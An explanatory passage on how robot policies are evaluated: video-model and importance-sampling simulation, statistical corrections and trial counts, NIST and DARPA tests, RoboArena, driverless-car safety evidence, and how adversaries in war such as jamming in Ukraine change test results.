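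Building a physics simulation of a new room takes a lot of manual work. Some researchers instead train a *video model* on recordings of robots, so that it predicts the next camera images from the current image and the robot's action. The policy chooses an action based on the predicted images, the model predicts the next ones, and these two steps repeat. A person or another AI model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. As Sedlacek and colleagues point out, testers can't set an object's mass or the lighting precisely in a video model, so it is better suited to ranking policies than to finding the conditions under which they fail.

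*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that an early video model preserved the relative ranking of policies. The model reproduced the arm's movements accurately but did poorly at showing realistic contact with objects. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and real success rates across a range of policies, with 50 simulated and 20 real trials per policy. With only 20 real trials, a policy's measured success rate can easily be off by 10 percentage points by chance, so even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, with five real trials per combination, and found that both of its video models made the tasks too easy.

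*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest agreement between predicted and real results, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 across six policies, each compared in 90 matched sessions. But its video model received the first image and the policy's full action sequence, instead of exchanging images and actions with the policy step by step. If those actions came from the real sessions, they already reflect what the robot saw. For example, a gripper that opens and closes a second time has probably missed the first time. Predicting the outcome of recorded actions is easier than predicting what a policy will do in closed loop.

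Video models often generate false successes, such as a cup that rises with the gripper even though the fingers missed it. The automatic judge that scores the videos can add more errors. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the judge was more lenient than people and sometimes reported success or near success in videos where the scene had hardly changed.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) argues that matching success rates don't establish that a video model reproduces how a policy fails. It compares how often each type of failure occurs and where success turns into failure. If a real robot fails in 30% of attempts because it drops the cup, and the simulated one fails in 30% because it never reaches the cup, the success rates match, but developers who rely on the simulation will fix the wrong problem.

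### Searching for rare failures

Random simulated trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a warehouse cart hits someone on one trip in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that 1,000 random simulated trips will include no collision. Engineers can instead let an optimisation algorithm look for one:

1. Describe a trip by a few numbers, such as the floor's friction, a person's walking speed and the moment when the person steps out.
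2. Simulate the trip and record how close it came to failure, for instance the smallest distance between cart and person.
3. Adjust the numbers to make that distance smaller, and repeat until the cart hits the person.

The algorithm uses the distance to measure its progress toward a collision, which it could not do with only a pass or fail result. The search finds a collision but does not estimate how often such collisions happen, and the conditions it finds may be too unlikely to matter.

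*Importance sampling* does estimate the rate. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then give each failure less weight to compensate:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), summed over the trials i = 1, …, N

F(xᵢ) is 1 if the policy fails under conditions xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The probability of those conditions is p(xᵢ) in use and q(xᵢ) in the simulated test.

Suppose one trip in 1,000 is hard, with a wet floor and a person stepping out, and the cart hits the person on 20% of hard trips and never on others. The engineers simulate 1,000 trips and make half of them hard, which gives about 100 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

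100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002

or one collision in 5,000 trips. To get an equally precise estimate from random trips, the engineers would need about 555,000 of them.

The estimate is accurate only if p is accurate. If one real trip in 200 is hard, the true collision rate is one in 1,000, and running more simulated trips will not correct the error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to earlier work that used importance sampling to assess self-driving cars. The real mix of environments is hard to model, so the resulting guarantees can be biased.

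A test that concentrates on one danger can also miss another. Suppose the cart also hits someone on one in 10,000 ordinary trips, which raises the true rate to 0.0003. The test's 500 ordinary trips have a 95% chance of including no such collision, which would leave the estimate near 0.0002. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 adds 0.002 to the estimate, making it more than seven times too high.

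Neither method can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. If all the simulated floors are rigid, changing their friction will not reveal that a humanoid falls on a soft mat. A simulator that ends each run at the first contact cannot show a car dragging a pedestrian, as a Cruise car did in 2023.

Simulated tests can also report failures that would not happen on the real robot, because an optimiser can find flaws in the simulator that look like failures of the policy. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends checking whether a policy can exploit a learned simulator's visual errors, false contacts or scoring mistakes. Engineers can screen the failures they find by recreating a sample on the real robot where this is safe.

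### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Engineers can use real trials to correct the simulator's success rate as well as to check it. Badithela and colleagues do this with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. They draw n + N environments at random from the conditions of interest and simulate all of them. They also run the real robot in n of these, again chosen at random. If fᵢ is the simulated score in environment i and Yᵢ the real one, the estimate of average real performance is

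μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers all the environments, and the second covers only the n that the robot also tried in reality.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated environments. In the 50 of those environments that also have real trials, it succeeds 36 times in simulation (72%) and 31 times in reality (62%). Simulation overestimates success by 10 percentage points there, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 70 − 10 = 60%. This is below the 62% from the real trials alone because those 50 environments were easier in simulation than the full set.

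The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator won't save any real trials. It saves some only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores Y do. When real and simulated scores are equally spread out and have correlation ρ,

Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − ρ) · Var(Y)

so ρ has to exceed 0.5. At ρ = 0.8 the variance falls to 40% of its original value, and with unlimited simulated trials, engineers could do without up to 60% of the real ones.

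This correlation is between individual trials of one policy, unlike the r in most of the validation studies above. A simulator may rank policies well but fail to predict which objects a given policy will drop. One reason is that a real robot may succeed once and then fail from the same starting position. To reduce this problem, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

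Researchers tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled the other objects. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score shrank from 18.7 to 16 points. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach an interval that narrow. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.

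With the vision-language-action model π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. About 500 extra simulated environments gave nearly all of that saving, because the remaining uncertainty came from the real trials. With only the three starting positions where π0 did well with most objects, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved nothing. The simulator distinguished easy positions from hard ones but couldn't predict the few failures in the easy ones.

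The confidence interval is valid only if the real trials are a random sample of the same conditions as the simulated ones. If an engineer runs real trials only where the robot is unlikely to break anything, the correction will be wrong everywhere else. Badithela and colleagues' test meets this condition only approximately, since their additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. The method also estimates an average, so it cannot replace a search for failures. Sixty real trials have a 6% chance of including a failure that happens once in 1,000 trials.

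Other researchers have started to use similar corrections. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to fine manipulation tasks. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses a related idea in training. The method resets the simulator to situations the real robot has been in, repeats the robot's actions there, and compares the results.

### Why agreement may not last

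A simulator's errors can depend on how good the policy is. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT, with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, in two video models. The paper's own model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The other model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured success rates, but they were 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points too low for the three best policies. Its estimate for the best policy was 66.7%, lower than its estimates for the next two, so a developer who relied on it would not have chosen the best version.

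*DreamTrue* (2026) found the opposite pattern in its comparison models, which overestimated weak policies because they turned failed grasps into successes. The paper's linear fit to their results gives a score of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds and about 100% for one that always succeeds. A correction measured on weak policies would therefore be wrong for strong ones. Both papers used ordinary simulators as their reference, so the errors relative to real robots could be larger.

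Using the simulator to choose policies also changes how well simulated scores agree with real performance, because developers who pick each new version by its simulated score favour versions that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. A correlation measured on policies that weren't selected this way can't be assumed to hold for the selected ones. Each new generation of policies therefore needs some real trials, especially of the strongest candidates, because the differences between them are the smallest and matter most to the choice.

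## Designing field trials and deciding how many are enough

Field trials are slow and expensive, so engineers usually run them in stages. They start where a failure does little harm, then add the conditions and people the robot will meet in use. At each stage they decide what to vary, how many trials to run and which results would stop the programme.

Field trials have to establish more than success at the task. In *Capability vs. Deployability*, Tinelli calls a robot "capable" if it performs its task reliably in a fairly controlled environment. A "deployable" robot also fails gracefully, can be maintained by people who didn't build it, and meets a commitment such as 99.5% uptime at a cost the customer accepts. For a robot that folds laundry eight hours a day, six days a week, 99.5% uptime allows about 14 minutes of downtime a week. Twenty short attempts in a laboratory provide almost no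 evidence that a robot can stay within that limit.

### Choosing the conditions

A testing programme begins with the operating domain. Say a company wants its warehouse cart to carry parcels across an outdoor yard, by day and night and in light snow. Its engineers list the *factors* that vary within this domain and choose a few *levels* of each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Surface | dry, wet, snowy |
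| Light | day, dusk, night |
| People nearby | none, a few, many |
| Load | empty, full |

These levels form 54 combinations, so ten trials of each would take 540 trials. Changing one factor at a time from a dry, daytime baseline takes only eight conditions, but then the cart never crosses snow with a full load. Engineers often compromise by choosing conditions so that every pair of levels from different factors occurs together at least once, which takes nine conditions here. If the cart fails in one of them, the engineers need further trials to find the cause, because each condition contains six pairs. Most combinations of three levels also remain untested.

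The order of the trials matters too. If the team runs all the dry trials in the morning and all the wet ones in the afternoon, it can't separate the effect of water from that of a low battery. Running the wet and dry trials in random order avoids this.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the test conditions explicitly, using several measures besides the success rate, analysing the results statistically and describing how the robot failed. Writing the plan down before the first trial helps, because it is tempting to redefine success after watching a robot nearly complete a task.

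### Repeatable tests for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads the development of more than 50 standard tests for *response robots*, remotely operated machines used by bomb technicians and emergency services. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, each test specifies an apparatus that anyone can build cheaply, a procedure for the operator, a measure of performance and a definition of a fault. Testers in different places can therefore compare their results directly.

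NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) describes one of these tests. The operator drives the robot along a 24-metre rope on the ground, keeping the rope between its wheels or tracks, then turns around an obstacle and comes back. Each complete lap earns a point. A lap counts as a fault if the rope becomes visible beside the robot, if anyone touches the robot, or if anyone helps the operator by sight or sound. The clock keeps running after a fault.

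NIST usually aims for 80% reliability with 80% confidence, which means that a robot below the required reliability should have at most a 20% chance of passing. Under its score sheet, a robot passes with no faults in 10 repetitions, one in 20 or three in 30. A robot that is exactly 80% reliable has an 11% chance of completing 10 repetitions without a fault. If testers extend the test to 20 and then 30 repetitions whenever the robot falls short, its total chance of passing rises to about 19.5%, just within the 20% limit. With the same extensions, a robot that is 95% reliable would pass about 95% of the time.

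NIST's slide deck *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* adds that operators should work where they can't see or hear the robot, and that testers should keep the robot's configuration the same throughout the tests. Otherwise a manufacturer could fit a heavy arm for the lifting test and remove it for the speed test, and no robot a customer could buy would match all the scores.

NIST varies lighting, wetness and other environmental conditions one at a time, which makes each one's effect easy to see but can miss harmful combinations. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) partly addresses this by combining tests after the robot has passed them individually. For example, the robot may have to reach for objects while standing on sloping ramps. Other tests, such as ASTM International's *ASTM E3380/E3380M-23* (2023), cover longer operation by measuring endurance on repeatable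 terrain. Robotics 24/7's *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots* describes a proposed standard for measuring how well legged robots withstand disturbances.

In NIST's assessments, the developer's expert operators drive the robot, so the scores show the best it can do. Other operators can then measure themselves against the expert. If the expert completes ten laps in ten minutes and a new operator completes four, the new operator's proficiency is 40%. A police force that buys the robot because of the expert's ten laps should expect fewer from its own operators at first.

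### From a closed course to gradual release

After tests of single abilities, engineers try the whole task on a closed course, where they can stage hazards such as a dummy stepping out from behind a truck. The robot then works at a real site with a supervisor who can stop it. If that goes well, the company releases a few robots without constant supervision and gradually adds more. For the cart, the rules for moving between stages might look like this:

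| Stage | Evidence for moving on | Evidence for going back |
|---|---|---|
| Single tests | Required reliability in every test | The same fault keeps recurring |
| Closed course | No collisions in any planned condition or staged hazard | A failure that nobody can explain |
| Supervised operation | Few interventions, none of which prevented an injury | The yard regularly presents conditions outside the operating domain |
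| Gradual release | The incident rate stays below a set limit as the fleet grows | A serious injury, or a fault that engineers thought they had fixed |

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a small version of this sequence before a new policy is tested at several universities. An automatic check confirms that the policy's inputs and outputs have the right format. A specially trained evaluator then runs it in a few scenes, ready to intervene before it damages the robot. Other evaluators receive the policy only after these two steps.

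The company should set its limits before each stage begins. Suppose it allows one minor collision per 1,000 trips and the carts have three in their first 500. If the true rate were at the limit, three or more would happen only 1.4% of the time, so the company should withdraw the carts and investigate. If it repeats this calculation after every trip, the chance of a false alarm at some point is higher than 1.4%. If the first collision breaks someone's leg, the company should act then rather than wait for a third, just as California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a single crash.

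Incident reports are much more useful if the robots also log uneventful trips. Two slips on wet ground in ten wet trips is a far higher rate than two in 2,000. The logs should record the software version, the weather, interventions and near misses, so that engineers can calculate rates for each condition. They should also record how many robots were working at once, because some problems, like Waymo's during the San Francisco power failure, occur only in fleets.

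### Competitions with unfamiliar courses

NIST publishes its tests in advance and says they "are not intended to surprise anybody". This lets operators practise, which makes comparisons fairer, but scores achieved after practice give little indication of how a robot and its crew will handle something new.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the DARPA Robotics Challenge for disaster-response robots. At the two-day finals in June 2015, each of 23 teams had an hour for its robot to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task that changed on the second day. The organisers interrupted communication between robots and operators, and the robots had no safety ropes. Many fell, and only three teams completed all eight tasks.

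The teams had practised most of the tasks beforehand, but testing each task separately would have made the robots look more reliable than they were. A robot that succeeds at each of eight tasks 90% of the time, independently, completes all eight in only 43% of attempts. Without a rope, a fall can also damage the robot and spoil every later task. NIST had designed a terrain of stacked crates for the competition, but the robots turned out to be too big and heavy for it, so the organisers used cinder blocks instead.

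In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams sent groups of robots into underground courses they had not seen, to find objects such as backpacks and phones and report each object's position. The two best teams in the final each scored 23 points out of a possible 40. One of them used ANYmal robots, which had already walked reliably in earlier rounds. Reliable walking was not enough for a full score, because a robot also has to search the right places, recognise objects, work out where it is and get its reports back to the surface.

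These competitions exposed weaknesses in whole systems better than rehearsed tests did, but they were worse at measuring those weaknesses. A team with one or two scored runs may win or lose by luck, and that is too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

### Repeatability and variety

Engineers can tell whether a change to the robot made a difference by keeping the test conditions fixed, so that little else changes, but they have to vary the conditions to learn whether a result holds elsewhere. When the number of trials is limited, running more of one kind leaves fewer for the other.

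Statisticians can estimate how much information a team loses by repeating trials in the same place. If it runs n trials in groups of m per site, and the results of two trials at one site have correlation ρ, the trials are worth about as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials at different sites. With ρ = 0.2, 100 trials at five sites are worth about 21 independent ones, while 100 trials at 50 sites are worth about 83. The five-site test does have an advantage. With 20 trials per site, engineers have a better chance of finding out why the robot fails at one of them.

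RoboArena combines the two approaches by keeping conditions the same within each comparison of two policies and letting them vary between comparisons. Atreya and colleagues tested seven policies at seven academic institutions, all on the same type of robot arm, a platform called DROID. Each comparison goes as follows:

1. A central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator receives only their network addresses and doesn't know which policies they are.
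2. The evaluator chooses a scene and a task, and writes an instruction for the robot.
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy and then the other, starting from conditions that match as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why.

The researchers turned these preferences into a ranking. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability θ and sets

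P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C about 84% of the time, even if no evaluator has compared them. But this assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which isn't true if evaluators choose their own tasks. The team therefore extended the model:

P(A beats B) = Σ ν_t · σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) · (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t)), summed over groups of tasks t

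Here ν_t is the share of tasks in group t, τ_t is their difficulty, and ψ_At is policy A's strength or weakness on them. The model estimates all of these from the preferences alone. Each term is roughly the chance that A does well and B doesn't. If A does well on 95% of easy tasks and B on 90%, only one of them does well in just 14% of comparisons. If they do well on 60% and 40% of harder tasks, that figure rises to 52%. Comparisons on very easy or very hard tasks therefore give little information about which policy is better.

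The evaluators made 612 comparisons. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 trials. The policies' average progress scores across all trials gave a reference ranking. RoboArena's rankings from paired comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The extended model did better than the standard one, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently.

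This is good evidence that a handful of fixed tasks can rank general-purpose policies badly, but the comparison favours RoboArena. The reference ranking used the same scenes and tasks as the paired comparisons, and two-sevenths of its trials came from those comparisons. A fairer check would compare both methods with results from new scenes. The scenes the evaluators chose also aren't a random sample of the places where people would use such a robot.

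Atreya and colleagues mention other limits. They used only one type of robot, and their method makes it hard to test a single factor, such as the camera angle. They did not study evaluators who deliberately give false ratings, and developers might learn to optimise for the ranking. The policies ran on remote servers, which adds a delay that hardly matters when objects are stationary but could affect faster tasks.

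### How many trials without a failure

Acceptance tests need an estimate of reliability, not a ranking. If a robot succeeds in each trial with probability R, independently of the others, it completes n trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. After n successes in a row, engineers can claim a reliability of at least R with confidence

C = 1 − Rⁿ

If a robot succeeds in all n trials, the minimum reliability supported at confidence level C is R = (1 − C)^(1/n). Twenty successes in twenty trials therefore support a reliability of only 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%, at 95% confidence. A robot that fails one time in ten still has a 12% chance of succeeding in all twenty.

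To find the number of trials for a given reliability, engineers solve for n instead:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Demonstrating a tenfold improvement in reliability therefore takes about ten times as many trials, and a single failure raises the number needed by more than half. Even a poor robot will eventually pass if the team keeps testing until it gets, say, 29 successes in a row, so the team has to choose the number of trials in advance or use a method that allows for early stopping.

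The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions of use. Suppose the cart completes 299 trips without a failure, all on dry ground, and then starts work in a yard where the ground is wet on 20% of trips. If it always fails on wet ground, its real reliability is 80%, although the test seemed to show 99%. More dry trips would increase the engineers' confidence in the 99% figure without correcting it.

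### Demonstrating that a car is safe

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, R is 1 − 0.0000000109, and n comes to 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

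Those miles would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to have an 80% chance of showing that it is lower than the human rate if it really is 20% lower:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
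|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no failures to match it | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars' death rate is only 5% lower, it takes 215 billion miles of driving to show the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate a car's safety in terms of deaths before it goes on sale. They recommended other methods as well, including simulation, pilot studies and regulation that changes as evidence comes in. Peter Ladkin, replying to Koopman on a safety mailing list, complained that the paper doesn't mention similar aerospace work from almost 25 years earlier.

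Waymo's record fits this analysis fairly well. Its miles so far show a much lower injury rate but are still too few to compare deaths separately. The size of the reduction helped, because large reductions take fewer miles to detect than small ones. Many of the miles came after release, from a commercial service that grew as the evidence accumulated.

The death rate for human drivers fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer, so a self-driving car that matches an old benchmark may fall short of a current one.

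After a software change, miles driven with the earlier version may no longer be good evidence of how safe the cars are. The fleet of 100 cars covers 420,000 miles a week. If the company updates the software weekly and counts only miles driven with the current version, a week without a death rules out only rates above about 713 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 650 times the human rate. In practice, engineers keep some earlier evidence after a small update, but they need a reason to think it still applies, such as a change confined to one function or repeated tests that show the same behaviour.

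### Comparing policies at the Toyota Research Institute

Comparing two policies also takes many trials. Suppose one policy has a true success rate of 50% and another has 60%. With 50 trials of each, an ordinary statistical test has only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes almost 400 trials of each policy.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is a good example of how to compare robot policies. To test whether pretraining on many tasks improves a policy for a two-armed robot, a team at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, adapted it to individual tasks, and compared it with policies trained on each task from scratch. The team ran 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones, usually 50 real or 200 simulated trials for each combination of policy,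 task and condition.

In the real trials, every policy attempted a task from the same starting arrangement, in random order, before the evaluator moved on to the next arrangement. Gradual changes in the room, such as daylight, therefore affected all policies about equally. Evaluators reset the objects by matching the live camera image to a transparent overlay of the intended scene, and they did not know which policy was running.

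The team scored each trial by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. This gives partial credit to a robot that completes most of a long task. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original scorers about whether the robot had succeeded in 2.3% of trials, and about 6.25% of the individual questions. Such errors are small compared with the effects the team was looking for, but they would matter in a test meant to demonstrate 99% reliability.

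To compare success rates, the team used a *sequential test*, which is applied after each pair of trials and allows the comparison to stop early. Repeating an ordinary test after every trial would eventually show a "significant" difference between many pairs of equally good policies. The sequential test limits the overall chance of such a false result to 5%. When the team compared more than two policies, it set a stricter standard for each comparison, because more comparisons add chances for a false result.

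Averaged over tasks, the adapted policy did better than policies trained from scratch, both in simulation and on real robots. On 16 simulated tasks from its pretraining, it was clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under distribution shift. Testing only under normal conditions would have missed much of the benefit. On a new task, it needed three to five times less data to match a policy trained from scratch.

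Some results reflected the test more than the robot's ability. The robot succeeded more often at turning a mug the right way up in reality than in simulation, probably because the simulator stopped at a time limit while human evaluators let the robot finish. When the team applied the same limit to the real trials, the success rate fell to about the simulated rate. In another simulated task, the adapted policy never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials, which an average over all the tasks would not have shown.

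The Toyota team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because a task that every policy completes can't distinguish between them. Its success rates therefore don't predict performance in a kitchen. The team also avoided types of distribution shift that would have made the robot fail in most starting arrangements. That makes sense for comparing policies, but an acceptance test that avoided them would omit the conditions users most need to know about.

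After the trials, the team found that a bug in the pretraining code had scaled some data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the bug's effect in simulation. The corrected policy did about as well as the original under normal conditions and better under distribution shift. The team also didn't repeat the training to measure how much results vary between runs, so chance in training could explain some of the differences. It warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they use too few trials.

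### Ways to bias a trial

Blind evaluation reduces observer bias, the tendency to see what one expects. An evaluator who knows which policy is new may reset the objects more carefully before its trials or give it longer to recover from a mistake. Hiding the policies' names doesn't always work, since one policy may move so jerkily that the evaluator recognises it. Clear scoring rules and a second reviewer help in such cases.

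Human help can also make a robot look more reliable than it is. NIST avoids this by counting any manual contact with the robot as a fault. Reliability is harder to judge on public roads, because a test driver has to take over before a crash, and then nobody knows whether the crash would have happened. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse such cases afterwards to work out what the car would have done. This is better than ignoring them, but it relies on the developers' own models of the car and other road users. A careful report would give both the total number of interventions and the number that the developers judged necessary.

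Selective reporting can mislead even if every published trial is genuine. Suppose a company runs five demonstrations of 20 attempts each with a robot that succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that at least one demonstration has no failures is 48%. If the company publishes only that one, viewers will see 20 successes out of 20, while the full record would show about 90 out of 100. Companies can avoid this by announcing the number of trials beforehand and publishing all the results, including those from sites where the robot did badly.

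Site choice can have an even larger effect, because the people running a trial often know where the robot works well. They may choose a tidy warehouse or a sunny city for good reasons, such as safety, but the results then apply only to similar places. An outside organisation could instead pick sites at random from a list of places within the operating domain. This costs more, and some site owners will refuse, perhaps those with the most difficult sites.

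Koopman warns that driverless-car companies have an incentive to choose a favourable baseline when comparing their cars with human drivers. For instance, they might count only crashes in which their car was mostly at fault, or compare easy driving with human averages that include hard driving. He adds that total crashes are not a sufficient measure of safety, because a new technology can shift risk from some people to others. If human drivers on certain streets had 100 crashes, 10 of them with pedestrians, and driverless cars had 60 over the same distance, 20 of them with pedestrians, total crashes would be 40% lower but crashes with pedestrians would have doubled.

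## What changes when an opponent shapes the environment

Testing a robot at randomly chosen sites gives a fair estimate of how often it will fail on streets or in warehouses, because the conditions there don't depend on its weaknesses. Rain, for example, is no more likely to fall on a robot that handles it badly. In war, an opponent looks for conditions in which the robot fails and creates them as often as possible. Conditions that exposed a weakness in one trial in a hundred can then become the normal conditions of use.

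### Average performance and the opponent's best reply

For a civilian robot, the main concern is average performance over the conditions c it encounters:

J_avg(π) = Σ p(c) · J(π, c)

Here p(c) is how often condition c occurs, and J(π, c) is the success rate of policy π in it. The weather sets p without regard to π. An opponent who knows the policy chooses the condition that suits it least:

J_opp(π) = min over c in C of J(π, c)

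C is the set of conditions the opponent can bring about. The worst-case objective in robot training has the same form, but here the opponent, not the engineers, decides which conditions are in the set and can add more later.

Take two imaginary drones. A pilot steers the first by radio, and the second finds its target with its own camera. Their success rates are:

| | Opponent jams the radio | Opponent sets out decoys |
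|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | 20% | 90% |
| Self-guided drone | 80% | 40% |

In a test with jamming in 10% of trials and decoys in the other 90%, the piloted drone succeeds 83% of the time and the self-guided one 44%. A buyer would choose the piloted drone based on these results. An opponent who finds out will jam every flight, reducing its success rate to 20%. The self-guided drone would have succeeded at least 40% of the time, whichever tactic the opponent chose.

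An army can do better than 40% by using both piloted and self-guided drones, if the opponent has to prepare before knowing which type is coming. If a share q of the drones is piloted, the success rate in per cent is 80 − 60q under jamming and 40 + 50q against decoys. The two rates are equal when q is 4/11, or about 36%, and the mix then succeeds about 58% of the time against either defence. But if the opponent can tell the drones apart, it can jam the piloted ones and use decoys against the self-guided ones. The same mix then succeeds only 33% of the time, which is worse than using self-guided drones alone.

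Real opponents rarely manage the best reply. Jamming, for example, takes equipment, covers a limited area and can disrupt the opponent's own radios. The opponent also needs time to discover what works. A robot's actual success rate is therefore usually above the minimum, but it tends to fall towards it as the opponent learns.

### How a test result goes out of date

If the opponent jams 10% of the piloted drone's flights in the first month, and each month after that extends the jamming to 30% of the flights that were still unaffected, the drone's success rate falls from 83% in the first month to 64%, 51% and then 42%. With 1,000 flights a month, the four-month average is 60%, with a statistical margin of only about 1.5 points, but it is 18 points above the fourth month's rate.

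Software updates raise a similar problem for driverless cars, but a company knows when it updates its cars, whereas an opponent introduces a new jammer without notice.

Opponents learn mainly by watching robots in action and examining the ones they capture. A new weapon may do very well in its first weeks because few people on the other side have studied it. Success rates can recover after the opponent adapts, because the robot's makers learn too. A field result needs a date and a place, and is most useful with a record of what the opponent was doing at the time.

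### Conditions that combat adds

Jamming can cut the radio link between a robot and its operator. A robot that relies on the operator for decisions then loses most of its ability to choose what to do. A delivery drone that loses contact can land and wait, but an opponent may capture a military drone that lands. An opponent can also stop a robot in a war by deliberately triggering the same fallback behaviour that makes it safe in a warehouse.

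Satellite navigation can disappear or give false positions. A robot detects a missing signal, but a false one may look normal. Run-time monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs are poorly suited to catching false signals, because the opponent tries to make them look familiar. A drone that navigates by its own motion sensors avoids this problem but accumulates error. If its estimate is off by 1% of the distance travelled, it will be 500 metres from its intended position after 50 km.

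Smoke and dust hide the scene, and shelling destroys buildings that a robot might use as landmarks. Small amounts of dirt can also cause failures. Some drones at the front in Ukraine trail an optical fibre instead of using radio, and Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, reports that a dirty connector can make the pilot lose control of the drone or lose the video picture. Soldiers there learned to clean the connectors after a technician showed them the damage under a microscope.

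An opponent can camouflage targets to look like their surroundings, or use decoys to make something worthless look like a target. Both methods exploit the cues a recogniser relies on, including cues its developers don't know about. An opponent who captures a robot can search for such cues at leisure, and a weakness in one robot is probably present in every other robot with the same software. Captured vehicles cause a different problem, because two identical tanks may then belong to opposite sides.

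A recogniser's target labels are less reliable where civilians and friendly forces greatly outnumber targets. If software correctly classifies 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian vehicles, and half the vehicles in its test are military, then 95% of those it labels military really are. On a road where one vehicle in 20 is military, only half of them are. The software's error rates are the same, but there are far more civilian vehicles for it to mislabel for each military one.

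Developers also have few labelled pictures of an opponent's newest equipment, partly because labelling requires someone who knows what the object was. After an attack, they often can't tell what happened. Say an army launches 100 drones, 40 send video until the end, and 32 of those hit their targets. The success rate among the recorded flights is 80%, but if nobody knows what happened to the other 60, the true rate could be anywhere between 32% and 92%. The unrecorded flights are unlikely to resemble the recorded ones, because jamming that cuts the video may also make the drone miss.

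According to the Kyiv Independent, military secrecy and company publicity make it hard to judge Western drones in Ukraine, but reports suggest that they perform poorly against Russian *electronic warfare*, the use of radio signals to block, deceive or locate an opponent. Most of the evidence below comes from companies that sell drones, soldiers who saw a few flights, or anonymous sources.

### Helsing's HX-2 in Ukraine

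The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, an attack drone with a stated range of up to 100 km and software that helps it find targets. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had held off on further orders after problems in frontline tests. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) traces the findings to a presentation dated November 20, 2025. Germany's Defence Ministry prepared the presentation, according to Kyiv Post, and only 25% of the drones were able to launch in tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment.

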